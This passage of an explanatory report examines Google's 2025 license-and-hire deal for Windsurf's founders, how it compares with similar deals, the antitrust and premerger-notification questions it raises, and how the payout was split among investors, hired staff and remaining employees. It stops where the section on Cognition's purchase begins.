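OpenAI might find the exception easier to get now. In June 2025 Microsoft could hold out over Windsurf while OpenAI was waiting for its approval to restructure, but Microsoft gave up that advantage in October. Microsoft still has a reason to refuse because it owns GitHub Copilot.

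## Google's $2.4 billion license and hiring deal

On July 11, 2025, the day OpenAI confirmed that its exclusivity period had expired, Google announced that it was hiring Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and some of their colleagues. It reportedly paid about $2.4 billion to hire them and license some of the technology they had built. Google did not buy Windsurf, which its existing shareholders continued to own.

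### How a license-and-hire deal works

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company pays a startup for a nonexclusive license to its technology and offers jobs to the staff it wants. The startup still owns the technology and may license it to others. The large company takes no shares in the startup and no control over it. The press often calls this a reverse acquihire.

The license and the job offers depended on each other. The engineers Google hired knew how Cascade decided which parts of a project to show a model, and Windsurf could have sued over its trade secrets if they had rebuilt that at Google without a license. The license would have been less useful without the engineers, because Google would have had to work out Windsurf's code on its own. The payment also made the deal acceptable to Windsurf's investors, who would otherwise have received nothing when the founders left.

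The table compares this with other ways of getting a startup's people. Individual contracts vary, so it shows the usual result.

| | Full acquisition | Ordinary acquihire | License-and-hire deal | Plain recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Buyer owns it | Buyer often owns it but shelves it | Startup owns it; buyer may use it | Startup owns it; new employer may not use it |
| Staff | Buyer employs them, though it may cut jobs | Buyer takes most or all of a small team | Buyer takes the people it chose | Those who accept an offer leave |
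| Customers | Buyer serves them | They usually lose the product | Startup keeps them | Startup keeps them |
| Brand | Buyer owns it | It usually disappears | Startup keeps it | Startup keeps it |
| Debts | They stay with the company, which the buyer now owns | The parties settle them from the price or in winding up the startup | Startup keeps them | Startup keeps them |

After a license-and-hire deal, the startup has almost everything it would have had if the buyer had simply recruited its staff, plus a large payment. The buyer avoids the startup's debts, leases and lawsuits, and doesn't have to employ or dismiss the people it doesn't want.

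### What Google confirmed, and what Windsurf kept

Google confirmed the hires and said it was not taking a stake in Windsurf, but declined to comment on the financial terms, according to Bloomberg. A person familiar with the deal said the license was nonexclusive, according to Newsio's *Google hires Windsurf CEO Varun Mohan, others in latest AI talent deal* (2025), a copy of a CNBC story. The $2.4 billion figure also comes from unnamed sources.

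Reports differ on what the $2.4 billion covered. *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, by Cai, Hu and Lamba for Reuters, reported that Google was paying the full amount in license fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing The Information, says the figure also includes several years of pay for the people Google hired. The Decoder's account is more likely, since Bloomberg's sources also described a payment for both talent and licensing rights. If so, Windsurf itself received less than $2.4 billion, though its investors still got cash and kept their shares.

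About 40 people went to Google with the founders, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*. That would be about 16% of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees, but the percentage understates the loss because those who left included the chief executive and members of the research and development team. Jeff Wang, previously head of business, became interim chief executive, and Graham Moreno, who had run global sales, became president. Cai and colleagues reported that Windsurf planned to concentrate on its enterprise customers, which was sensible because it had kept its salespeople and lost many of its researchers.

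Windsurf could still sell and improve its editor, and license the technology to anyone else, including Google's competitors. It could also sell itself, which it did three days later. But no buyer could get exclusive rights to the technology, because a nonexclusive license normally continues when the owner changes. Cognition therefore bought code that Google was presumably still allowed to use. It is unclear how much of the code that was, because the person familiar with the deal said only that the license covered "certain" Windsurf technology.

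### Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Groq

Google had made a similar deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI 11 months earlier, and other technology companies had also made such deals. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden described several of them in a letter dated February 4 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

| Startup and buyer | Date | Sum | What became of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
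| Inflection AI, Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million, reported | It turned from its consumer chatbot to business customers |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | Not announced | It continued as a much smaller company |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion, reported | It kept its chatbot app and relied more on other companies' models |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $17 billion, from Nvidia's accounts | It continues to operate independently |

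The sums grew about 26-fold in the 21 months between the Inflection and Groq deals. Groq designs chips for inference, or running trained AI models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* confirms that the rest of Groq continued operating.

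All four startups survived their deals, but two stopped competing with the biggest companies as they had before. Inflection and Character.AI had been training their own large models to rival those companies' models, and both pulled back from that work.

The senators grouped these deals with Meta's June 2025 deal for Scale AI, which prepares AI training data. Meta hired Scale's chief executive but also bought 49% of the company for more than $14 billion, so the deal was not a license-and-hire deal in the sense used here.

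The Groq deal is the easiest to examine because Nvidia had to report it to shareholders. The senators and much of the press put it at $20 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cites Nvidia's annual filing, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and had to pay another $4.0 billion, including interest, within a year. In late April, Nvidia still owed almost all of the second payment, which it listed in its accounts as "accrued purchase consideration" (NVIDIA, 2026).

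Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, as goodwill. Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately, and it includes staff and their know-how. Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, not when it just buys assets. Nvidia's accountants therefore treated a deal that Nvidia calls a license as the acquisition of a business. Antitrust law has its own definitions, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia had to notify regulators, but it weakens the claim that Nvidia only licensed some technology.

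Google's accounts are less clear about Windsurf. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), named only one acquisition, its pending purchase of the security company Wiz. Alphabet added about $1.3 billion of goodwill from all sources in the first nine months of the year. Even if all of it came from Windsurf, it would account for only 54% of the reported $2.4 billion. Some of the rest could be pay, which a company records as an expense as employees earn it.

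### Premerger notification and the Clayton Act

Under American law, whether companies must tell the government about a deal before completing it is a separate question from whether the deal is legal.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning an acquisition above a certain size to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before closing. Either agency can demand more documents, which often adds months. The reported price of Google's deal, $2.4 billion, was about 19 times the basic 2025 threshold of $126.4 million.

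But the Act applies to acquisitions of voting shares or assets, and Google took no shares. The FTC can treat an exclusive license as an asset because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others. An owner who grants a nonexclusive license keeps both rights. A company also can't transfer its employees as assets, because each of them decides whether to accept the new job. Cai and colleagues explained at the time that the deal needed no advance review for these reasons.

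Structuring the deal as a license and hiring agreement let it take effect faster. Wang took over from Mohan immediately on July 11. If Google had signed an ordinary purchase that day and notified the agencies at once, it would normally have had to wait until about August 10 to close the deal, and much longer if they had asked for more documents. Google signed its $32 billion agreement to buy Wiz in March 2025, and Alphabet still expected that deal to close in 2026.

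Whether a deal is legal depends mainly on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Section 7 applies to deals of any size, including those that nobody had to report. Because of the word "may", the government doesn't have to wait for prices to rise before challenging a deal.

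The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines give a rough numerical test, based on an index of how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of every company's market share, in percentage points. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market.

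Two examples with invented market shares show how the presumption works. If Google had 6% of the market for AI coding tools and Windsurf had 4%, a full merger would have raised the index by 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 points, too little to trigger the presumption. If Nvidia had 80% of a market for AI chips and Groq had 1%, a merger would raise the index by 2 × 80 × 1 = 160 points, to a level far above 1,800. A dominant company can therefore trigger the presumption by absorbing a tiny rival, while a company with a smaller share could absorb a bigger rival than that without triggering it. The agencies can still challenge a deal on other grounds.

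### The argument that these deals are mergers

The senators called the deals involving Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq "de facto mergers". Their letter does not set out the argument in steps, but it amounts to something like this:

1. The buyer gets what it wanted from the startup, namely its best people and the use of its technology.
2. It pays about as much as it would for the whole company.
3. The startup that remains is too weak to compete as it did before.
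4. The deal therefore reduces competition as much as a merger would.
5. The law should judge a deal by its substance, whatever the companies call it.
6. Therefore the agencies should review these deals as they review mergers, and block or reverse any that break the law.

The price Google reportedly paid was too high for a routine software license that competitors could also buy. It was 80% of what OpenAI had offered for all of Windsurf, and almost twice the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2024.

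OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf would have brought it talent, technology and a user base, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Google got the talent and technology, but Windsurf kept its customers, who accounted for $82 million in annualized sales. To compete for them, Google had to build a product and persuade them to switch.

The third premise is the weakest. The senators' best evidence for it is Scale AI, which cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment. Scale also lost Google, its largest customer, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". But according to the senators' own account, customers left because they saw Scale as part of Meta, a competitor. Meta's 49% stake was surely a large part of the reason, and a license-and-hire deal includes no such stake.

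Ownership seems to have affected Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic cut most of that access when it expected OpenAI to own Windsurf, and restored it soon after Google hired the founders and Cognition bought the rest of the business. If Google had bought all of Windsurf, Anthropic would have had the same reason to restrict access as it had with OpenAI.

Still, it's hard to credit Google's deal with Windsurf's survival. After losing its founders, the company spent only a weekend on its own before Cognition rescued it, and nobody knows how it would have done after a year under Wang with no buyer. The senators wrote that Cognition "eventually" acquired the remaining parts, though this took only three days. They could fairly reply that a company unable to go on alone would be expected to sell quickly.

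### Workers' rights and the nonexclusive license

A common and serious defense of these deals is that workers may change jobs, especially in California, where agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor are generally void. Mohan and Chen could have left for Google at any time. An agency that tried to block their move would be stopping specific people from taking jobs, which is much harsher than stopping one company from buying another.

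The employees' right to resign is a defense of the hiring, but it doesn't explain the $2.4 billion. A company that only recruits people doesn't pay their old employer. Google did pay Windsurf, and its license let the engineers continue work they could not simply have taken with them. The agencies could object to this deal between the companies without denying that anyone may resign.

The license also isn't exclusive, so Windsurf lost no technology and could even have licensed it to Microsoft. This helps defend the deal, because it distinguishes it from a purchase meant to close a competitor down. But AI coding tools go out of date quickly, and Cognition has since retired Cascade, one of the features Windsurf had in July 2025. Keeping the rights to existing code was worth much less than being able to develop new code, and many of the people who could do that had gone to Google.

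The best defense of Google's deal is that Windsurf survived and went to a Google competitor. After July 14, developers could choose between Cognition's version of Windsurf and whatever Google's new team might build. Windsurf's merger with Cognition left one fewer independent company, but the senators did not object to that merger, and a full acquisition by OpenAI would have had the same effect.

For Windsurf, then, the step from the first three premises to the fourth looks doubtful. The argument fits Groq better, because Nvidia already dominated AI chips, Groq was trying to take business from it, and no competitor bought what was left of Groq.

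### Whether the purpose was to avoid review

The senators could point to an existing rule for the fifth premise. Federal regulations require the agencies to disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" their obligations, and to look at the substance of the transaction. But when the senators quoted the rule, they replaced its reference to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act with "antitrust law" in brackets, which makes the rule seem broader than it is. The rule can establish that two companies should have notified the government and waited, but it can't make a harmless deal illegal. To show that a deal itself is illegal, the agencies need Section 7 or another law.

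In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. A regulator can therefore accept most of the senators' argument about the form of a deal and still allow it.

The American rule depends on a deal's purpose, which is difficult to prove from outside. Walker (2025), in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, published by Carta, which keeps share records for startups, stated as fact that Google structured the license to avoid regulatory scrutiny. This is plausible because Google was a defendant in two federal antitrust cases at the time, and buying Windsurf would have given the same officials another reason to examine Google.

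But Google also had ordinary reasons for choosing this structure. It wanted particular people and did not need a second sales force. It also had reason to move quickly, because in July 2025 an engineer with an offer from Google could easily have had one from Meta as well. Much of the delay in a purchase comes from the review, though, so wanting to move fast and wanting to avoid review are nearly the same motive. An investigator would look for documents that show which motive the executives had, such as an early plan to buy the company that they dropped after lawyers estimated how long approval would take.

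### Enforcement up to December 2026

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on January 16, 2026 that the agency would look into acquihires by large technology companies. Less than three weeks later, the senators wrote to Ferguson and to Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, asking both agencies to scrutinize the deals and to block or reverse any that violated antitrust law. The senators described Ferguson's announcement as a decision to investigate, but the Bloomberg video they cite has the milder word "review" in its title.

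According to the U.S. Senate letter, the FTC had by then opened an investigation into Microsoft and Inflection and an informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept. The Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI. The senators listed no investigation of Google's deal with Windsurf.

Bloomberg reported the Character.AI investigation in May 2025, less than two months before Google made its deal with Windsurf. Google's lawyers must have known that using the same structure again could attract attention. Google may have been confident that the structure was lawful, or it may have thought the likely penalty was small compared with the potential gain.

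On September 9, 2026, the *New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the department opened the investigation shortly after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The senators' letter therefore probably didn't prompt the investigation. Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

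The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to unwind the deal, according to the same report. A fine for failing to notify would hardly deter Nvidia. The maximum set in 2025 was $53,088 for each day of violation, so a full year would cost:

365 × $53,088 ≈ $19.4 million

That is about 0.1% of the $17 billion Nvidia agreed to pay, and it would be about 0.8% of a $2.4 billion deal. A company that saved several months by skipping the review might consider it a bargain in either case. The investigation could matter more for later deals, because they would lose much of their speed advantage if a nonexclusive license and job offers were found to require notification.

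None of these inquiries had led to a publicly announced fine or lawsuit by September, two and a half years after the Inflection deal. The senators' demand to reverse deals has also become less practical. A court could cancel Google's license, but it couldn't order Mohan to return to a company that Cognition has since absorbed and renamed.

How aggressively the agencies pursue these deals will depend partly on politics. The Supreme Court has weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The FTC has also begun to challenge mergers only in federal court instead of before its own in-house judges, according to *FTC's Ferguson*, also in Law360. If it objected to a license-and-hire deal under that policy, it would have to persuade a federal judge that a nonexclusive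 license and employee resignations together amounted to an acquisition.

### Mohan's team and Antigravity

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said the new hires would work on "coding agents, tool use, and much more" for Gemini, according to Business Today (2025). Their best-known product so far is Antigravity, an editor that Google released on November 18, 2025, four months after the deal and on the same day as its Gemini 3 model.

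Like Windsurf, Antigravity is built on Visual Studio Code and combines a full editor with an agent that can edit files and run commands. Antigravity's agents can also operate a web browser, so an agent that has changed an online shop's checkout page can open the page, put two items in a basket and check the total. The agent then gives the developer what Google calls artifacts, including task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings of its browser session. A developer can check a short recording faster than a list of every command, but a recording of one successful purchase won't reveal a bug that appears only with a second discount code.

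It also launched with a separate view, called the Manager, for starting and supervising several agents at once. Windsurf's former leaders shipped this view at Google almost five months before Cognition introduced a similar one, the Agent Command Center, in Windsurf 2.0. The idea was common by then, so Cognition did not necessarily copy it from Google.

Google also offered other companies' models in Antigravity from the start, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore willing to have Claude in an editor owned by another model maker, which complicates the explanation Jared Kaplan gave for cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic may have objected to OpenAI in particular more than to model makers in general. Google is also one of Anthropic's large investors and suppliers of computing power.

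It's uncertain how much of Windsurf's licensed technology is in Antigravity. Antigravity's resemblance to Windsurf is weak evidence that it uses the technology, because much of the resemblance comes from Microsoft's public code and the people Google hired from Windsurf would probably make similar choices again. Because of the license, they didn't have to avoid their earlier work, which probably helps explain how they released an editor in four months. Their contribution to Gemini's coding ability is even harder to determine, since many other people at Google were working on the same models.

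Antigravity also matters to the antitrust argument because it gave developers another editor to choose from. Google might have built one without Mohan's team, though probably later.

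## How the money was divided

Windsurf's investors made several times their money from Google's deal, and about 40 people got well-paid jobs at Google. Roughly 200 employees stayed behind, and many of them got nothing until Cognition bought the company three days later. They missed out on the Google deal mainly because of the rules on when a startup's employees own their shares.

### An engineer ten months into the job

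Startups usually pay employees partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the shares rise above that price, the employee can profit from the difference. Employees earn their options gradually, typically over four years, in a process called vesting. Most grants also have a cliff, usually of one year, and anyone who leaves before then gets none of the options. On the first anniversary, a full year's options vest at once, and the rest vest monthly.

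Suppose an engineer called Ana joined the company in September 2024, with options on 48,000 shares at $1 each. She earns 1,000 options for each month of work. When Google made its deal in July 2025 she had worked for ten months, enough for 10,000 options, but because of the cliff none of them had vested. If a buyer pays $11 a share, each option is worth $10:

- Ten months' options: 10,000 × $10 = $100,000
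- The whole grant: 48,000 × $10 = $480,000

In a full acquisition, the buyer often pays cash for vested options and takes over the unvested ones to give employees a reason to stay, according to *What happens to equity awards in an M&A transaction*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. On those terms, Ana would get nothing on the day of the sale. If she still worked there two months later, a quarter of her grant would vest, probably in the buyer's shares.

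Some contracts provide for acceleration, which makes options vest early. According to Crowley Law's *Single vs double trigger vesting acceleration*, single-trigger acceleration can take effect when the sale closes, while double-trigger acceleration usually also requires a second event. The second event is typically the buyer dismissing the employee. According to Terms.Law, a legal website, a founder who hasn't reached the cliff at the time of a sale may get no vesting, full vesting, or vesting in proportion to the time worked. For Ana these would mean $0, $480,000 or $100,000, though a recently hired engineer is unlikely to have negotiated full vesting.

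Google's deal gave her less reason to expect a payout. The day after the deal, Walker noted that acceleration clauses usually depend on an acquisition, and this was explicitly not one. He added that even vested options are not shares until the employee exercises them by paying the fixed price.

The table shows how Ana would fare in each deal, using the invented price of $11 a share for the full acquisition.

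| Deal | What Ana gets at once | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full acquisition, no acceleration | $0 | It vests over time if the buyer takes it over and she stays |
| Full acquisition, vesting for time worked | $100,000 | It depends on her contract |
| Full acquisition, full acceleration | $480,000 | Nothing is left to vest |
| Google's deal, if Google doesn't hire her | $0 | She keeps unvested options in a company without its founders |
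| Google's deal, if Google hires her | Her new salary | She reportedly starts a new four-year schedule, in Google shares |
| Cognition's purchase | The value of 10,000 options at Cognition's price | It depends on her terms at Cognition |

### Where Google's $2.4 billion went

TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that about $1.2 billion went to investors and about $1.2 billion to pay packages for the roughly 40 people Google hired. More than $100 million stayed in the company, along with some 200 employees Google had not hired. Sacra's *Codeium* gives the same split between investors and pay.

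The pay packages average $30 million a person ($1.2 billion ÷ 40). This average is a poor guide to what a typical engineer got, because the 40 or so people probably included the two founders, whose packages were surely much larger than most.

Sacra puts the investors' overall return at roughly four times the $243 million that Windsurf had raised. The numbers suggest a little more:

$1.2 billion ÷ $243 million ≈ 4.9

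Four times $243 million is $972 million, which leaves about $228 million of the investors' half unexplained. Some of it may have gone to employees with vested shares or stayed in the company as part of the $100 million, or Sacra may have rounded down heavily.

Greenoaks, one of Windsurf's main investors, reportedly received about $500 million for a 20% stake. This allows an estimate of the price Google was in effect paying for the whole company, and of how much of it the investors owned:

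- Implied price: $500 million ÷ 0.20 = $2.5 billion
- Implied stake of all investors: $1.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion = 48%

Both results are inferences that assume every investor got the same price per share. The first, $2.5 billion, is more than Google's entire payment, half of which was for salaries and shares at Google. This makes sense if Google paid the investors as though it were buying all of Windsurf, and paid the founders and their chosen colleagues for their stakes through their pay packages at Google. At that price, the 52% that investors didn't own would be worth $1.3 billion, which equals the pay packages plus the $100 million left behind. The figures are so rounded that the match could be a coincidence.

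Investors' returns also varied widely around the average. In August 2024, a group led by General Catalyst invested $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation included the new money, they bought 12% of the company. At the implied price, their stake would have been worth $300 million, twice what they had paid 11 months earlier. Earlier investors, who bought at much lower valuations, must have made considerably more than four times their money.

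### The people Google hired

Half of Google's payment went to investors for shares they already owned. The other half went to the new Google employees, and at least part of it was future pay that they would lose if they left.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a blog post that relies on unnamed sources, says that everyone who joined Google from Windsurf lost their vested Windsurf stock and got new Google shares that vest over four years. TechCrunch reported only that some of those hired had their vesting restarted. With a restart, someone like Ana, who had nothing vested, would lose ten months of progress toward vesting. An employee who had been there three and a half years would have earned 42 of 48 monthly portions, or 87.5% of the original grant, and would start again from zero.

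One early employee in roughly that position complained publicly that Google's offer was worth 1% of the value of his shares. He apparently had a day to decide. The blog offers a possible explanation for the figure, assuming he owned 1% of Windsurf, worth $24 million at Google's price. If Google replaced those shares with a grant of equal value spread over 48 months, he would receive $500,000 in the first month, or about $250,000 after 50% tax, which is roughly 1% of $24 million.

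The blogger admits that this reading is tortured. But the simpler reading is that the whole offer was worth $240,000, or $60,000 a year, which is hard to believe when the average package was $30 million. The blogger also notes that Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup investor Y Combinator, had indicated that the employee should have received a large payout. The terms of the offer aren't public, so the 1% figure is still unexplained.

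### Conflicting reports about the people left behind

Over the weekend after Google's announcement, nobody outside the company knew for certain who would be paid. *Google “Acquires” Windsurf* (Tsai, 2025) collects posts on the subject, including one from Dave Pack, who had spoken to a senior Windsurf employee. Pack wrote that current employees would get no payout and that all the cash was going to the founders and investors. Jordi Hays of the technology show TBPN had heard much the same, and wrote that those who stayed would lose out even if their shares had vested, though they would own 100% of what remained.

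The Information reported that employees with vested shares would receive cash and those without would not, as Siegler noted at the time. Many of those without vested shares had joined in the past year. The Information's source had spoken to Windsurf's leadership, which makes this account more reliable than the others. In *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* (2025), Walker first condemned the executives based on Hays's report, but the post now opens with a correction that agrees with The Information's account. Walker adds that most of the employees had not reached the one-year cliff. If so, probably more than 100 people were in Ana's position.

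Reports also disagreed about who now owned Windsurf. If Hays was right, the staff owned all of it. But sources told Reuters that the investors would keep their stakes and also be paid through the license fee, according to a copy of the story in Al Riyadh Daily. Ownership mattered because the owners would have had first claim on any money paid out to shareholders.

### What the employees could claim

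Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, was among the harshest critics. He called Windsurf a bad example of founders leaving their teams behind without sharing the proceeds, and said he would not work with such founders again. His criticism is fair only if the employees had some claim to the money and the founders could have paid them without destroying the company.

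Ana had a weak contractual claim because her options had not vested and no buyer had acquired the company. Unless her agreement defined an acquisition unusually broadly, Windsurf owed her only her salary.

But startup employees rely on their founders as well as the contract. Garfinkle (2025) explains in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* that they accept the risk of joining a young company partly because they trust its founders to look after as many of them as possible in a sale. In *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle*, Danco (2025) compares a startup's stock to a cable television package. Cable customers all buy the same channels, though some want sports and others history. Likewise, a startup's investors, executives and junior staff hold much the same stock, though they want different things from it, and a good sale pays them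 all together. If a buyer can pay the most sought-after people separately, they have reason to bargain for separate terms from the start, and the founder will find it harder to get everyone to back one company.

Employees in Ana's position also lost the chance of a job at a large company. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, argued that these deals most hurt staff who were never likely to get rich but could count on such a job if their startup did badly. Semafor's *Employment woes are coming for startup talent* (2025) quotes his warning that this threatens "the social contracts between employees, startups, and investors". OpenAI's purchase might also have paid Ana nothing at first, but she could reasonably have expected to keep working and vesting at OpenAI.

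Ana knew that options are a gamble, but the risk she had accepted was that Windsurf would fail. Instead, it attracted a $2.4 billion payment, and its investors made at least four times their money.

Spenser Skates, chief executive of the software company Amplitude, told Garfinkle that the founders were like the captain who fled the sinking *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship on which 32 people died. The comparison is much too strong for a dispute about pay. Skates also advised job applicants to ask founders outright whether they plan to leave. This is sensible, though a founder who says no may still change their mind if a company like Google makes an offer.

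### In defense of the founders and investors

Paying the investors is easy to justify. The columnist Matt Levine, quoted in 12 Grams of Carbon, asked who would invest in an AI startup if Google could hire away its founder and leave the investment worthless. The same reasoning also applies to employees, who invest their time. If Google can make their options worthless by hiring the founder, they should ask for higher salaries instead of options.

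Tan gave a more personal defense, writing that Mohan and his team had built something great and didn't "deserve to be dragged", according to TechStory. Even if he is right, that doesn't show whether the team shared the money properly.

Siegler offers a better defense. Companies normally speed up at least some vesting when they are sold, so regulators might have taken faster vesting at Windsurf as a sign that Google was really buying the company. The founders and Google's lawyers may well have worried about this. Still, Windsurf could have paid its staff bonuses from its own cash without calling them part of the deal.

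In a post that Tsai reproduces, the investor Balaji Srinivasan wrote that the founders had probably meant the $100 million for the employees all along, since it closely matched the value of their unvested shares. He thought that, for legal reasons, Mohan could say only that paying out the money was "an option". In his account, the remaining shareholders could then distribute it and close the company, with much the same result as an ordinary sale.

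### Whether $100 million was enough

Divided evenly, the money would have given each remaining employee at most about half a million dollars:

$100 million ÷ 200 = $500,000

Srinivasan proposed to distribute the money as a dividend, but dividends go to shareholders. Ana had only unvested options, so she would have received nothing unless the company first let them vest. If the investors kept their stakes, as Reuters reported, they could also have claimed $48 million of the dividend, because they held 48% of the company according to the Greenoaks figures. That would have left at most $260,000 per employee, assuming employees owned all the other shares.

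Paying out the full $100 million would also have put Windsurf out of business. Sacra describes its gross margins as "very negative", and it had salaries to pay. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, 200 employees would have cost $50 million a year. At that rate, the $100 million would have lasted at most two years, and less once Windsurf had covered its losses on models.

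But the founders and investors didn't have to choose between paying everything and paying nothing. They could have waived the cliff and paid people only for the months they had worked. Nobody short of a one-year cliff has worked more than 12 months of a 48-month schedule, and employees past the cliff have already vested their earlier months. So if Srinivasan was right that the unvested shares were worth about $100 million, paying for time worked would have cost no more than:

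12/48 × $100 million = $25 million

That would have left at least $75 million to run the company. The estimate depends on Srinivasan's figure, which he calculated as an outsider, and on everyone having an ordinary four-year schedule. Even if it is too low by half, Windsurf could apparently have paid Ana and stayed in business.

Khosla's criticism is therefore partly right. The founders went to Google without settling who would get the money they left behind, when a fairly small payment would have covered the strongest claims. But they did leave a lot of money, and no public evidence shows that they broke a contract.

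### What Cognition offered

Wang and the other remaining executives spent that weekend arranging a sale. They had several possible buyers, and Cognition offered the best terms, including more for employees, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Siegler.

Cognition announced on July 14 that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds. It waived the vesting cliff for employees and accelerated vesting for their work so far. Employees who had no stock would get vested shares based on how long they had worked there, the *Times* reported. This arrangement is close to the middle option Terms.Law describes, in which people are paid for their time.

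Ana would therefore have had 10,000 vested options, and she would have made $10,000 for every dollar per share that Cognition paid above her fixed price of $1. Cognition didn't publish its price, and the company it was buying had lost its founders and many of its researchers. So she should not have expected the $100,000 she might have received in a full acquisition at $11 per share, but on July 13 she had no assurance of getting anything.

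In Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025), Wang recalled employees crying after the Google announcement and applauding for several minutes when they heard about the sale to Cognition. He said the sale had preserved their jobs and pay, though Cognition was by then offering nine months' pay to anyone who preferred to leave.

The founders deserve little credit for this result, since Wang's team negotiated it after they had gone. The cash the founders left in the company may have helped, because it gave Wang time to bargain and made Windsurf more attractive to buy. Danco was delighted that Windsurf's employees had come out well but still thought the deal set a bad precedent, since the next group of employees might not find a buyer in a weekend.

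### Startup contracts since 2025

In July 2025, the investor Daniel Dart told Garfinkle he expected the episode to change what startups and new employees discuss when they first meet. Henry Shi, a co-founder of Super.com, doubted that employees had the leverage to get better terms. Yohei Nakajima, another investor, hoped for common standards for how such deals treat staff.

Investors seem to have gained more protection than employees since then. EquityZen, which runs a market for shares in private companies, says some newer charters count a license combined with a mass transfer of staff as a liquidation event, which obliges the company to pay its shareholders. Charters may also give investors a veto if executives and key staff would receive more than a set share of the total payment, including pay from their new employer. EquityZen does not say how many startups have adopted these terms.

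Neither change would have helped Ana much. About half of Google's payment went to the people it hired, so a cap of, say, 30% on that share would have given Windsurf's investors a vote. But they were making several times what they had invested and had good reason to approve. The wider definition of a liquidation event would have helped people who already owned shares. An employee with unvested options would need an agreement that accelerates vesting in an acquisition and counts a license-and-hire deal as one. There is little evidence that ordinary employees have won such terms.

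Employees' treatment in these deals has improved more than their contracts have, at least in the largest deal. When Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, Groq's employees did much better than Windsurf's had under Google's deal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Groq dropped the vesting cliff for everyone who had been there less than a year. All employees would be paid for their vested shares. Those joining Nvidia would also get Nvidia stock in place of their unvested shares, at the same valuation but vesting over time, and those staying would get a stake in the continuing business. About 90% of Groq's staff were joining Nvidia, whereas Google took about 16% of Windsurf's.

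On Groq's terms, at $11 a share, Ana would have received $100,000 for her ten months. If she had moved to Nvidia, she would also have been due $380,000 in Nvidia stock. Groq could offer this partly because Nvidia was paying at nearly three times the valuation investors had given Groq that fall.

The Groq payouts weaken the argument that Windsurf's founders could not have helped their staff without alarming regulators. Groq dropped its vesting cliffs for employees, and the companies still called the deal a license. No public report has linked the Justice Department's investigation of that deal to the payouts.

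## What Cognition bought and what it gained

Three days after Google hired Windsurf's founders, Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, reportedly for about a tenth of what Google had paid. Cognition's latest valuation at the time was $4 billion, and in December 2026 investors valued it at $78 billion. Windsurf's customers and salespeople helped early in that rise, but there is little evidence that they caused most of it.

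### From Friday afternoon to Monday morning

Jeff Wang's account of the weekend begins with an all-hands meeting on Friday, July 11. The staff had been expecting a payout from the sale to OpenAI, according to the TechCrunch report *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid* (Temkin, 2025). Instead, their founders were going to Google. Wang and Cognition were in touch by message at about 5:30 that afternoon. They had a letter of intent on Saturday and signed the definitive agreement at 9:30 on Monday morning, 64 hours after the message.

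OpenAI had spent two months trying to buy Windsurf without completing the deal. Cognition had no partner like Microsoft with a claim on whatever it bought, so it avoided the dispute that had troubled OpenAI's purchase. Windsurf also had more reason to hurry, since the longer it went without a buyer, the more customers and engineers it risked losing.

Latham & Watkins advised Cognition on the purchase, supplying specialists in intellectual property, pay and tax, as well as antitrust lawyers in California, Washington, London and Brussels. But nobody can read several hundred customer contracts closely in a weekend, so Cognition probably accepted more risk than a buyer with two months to review them would have.

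### What Cognition got

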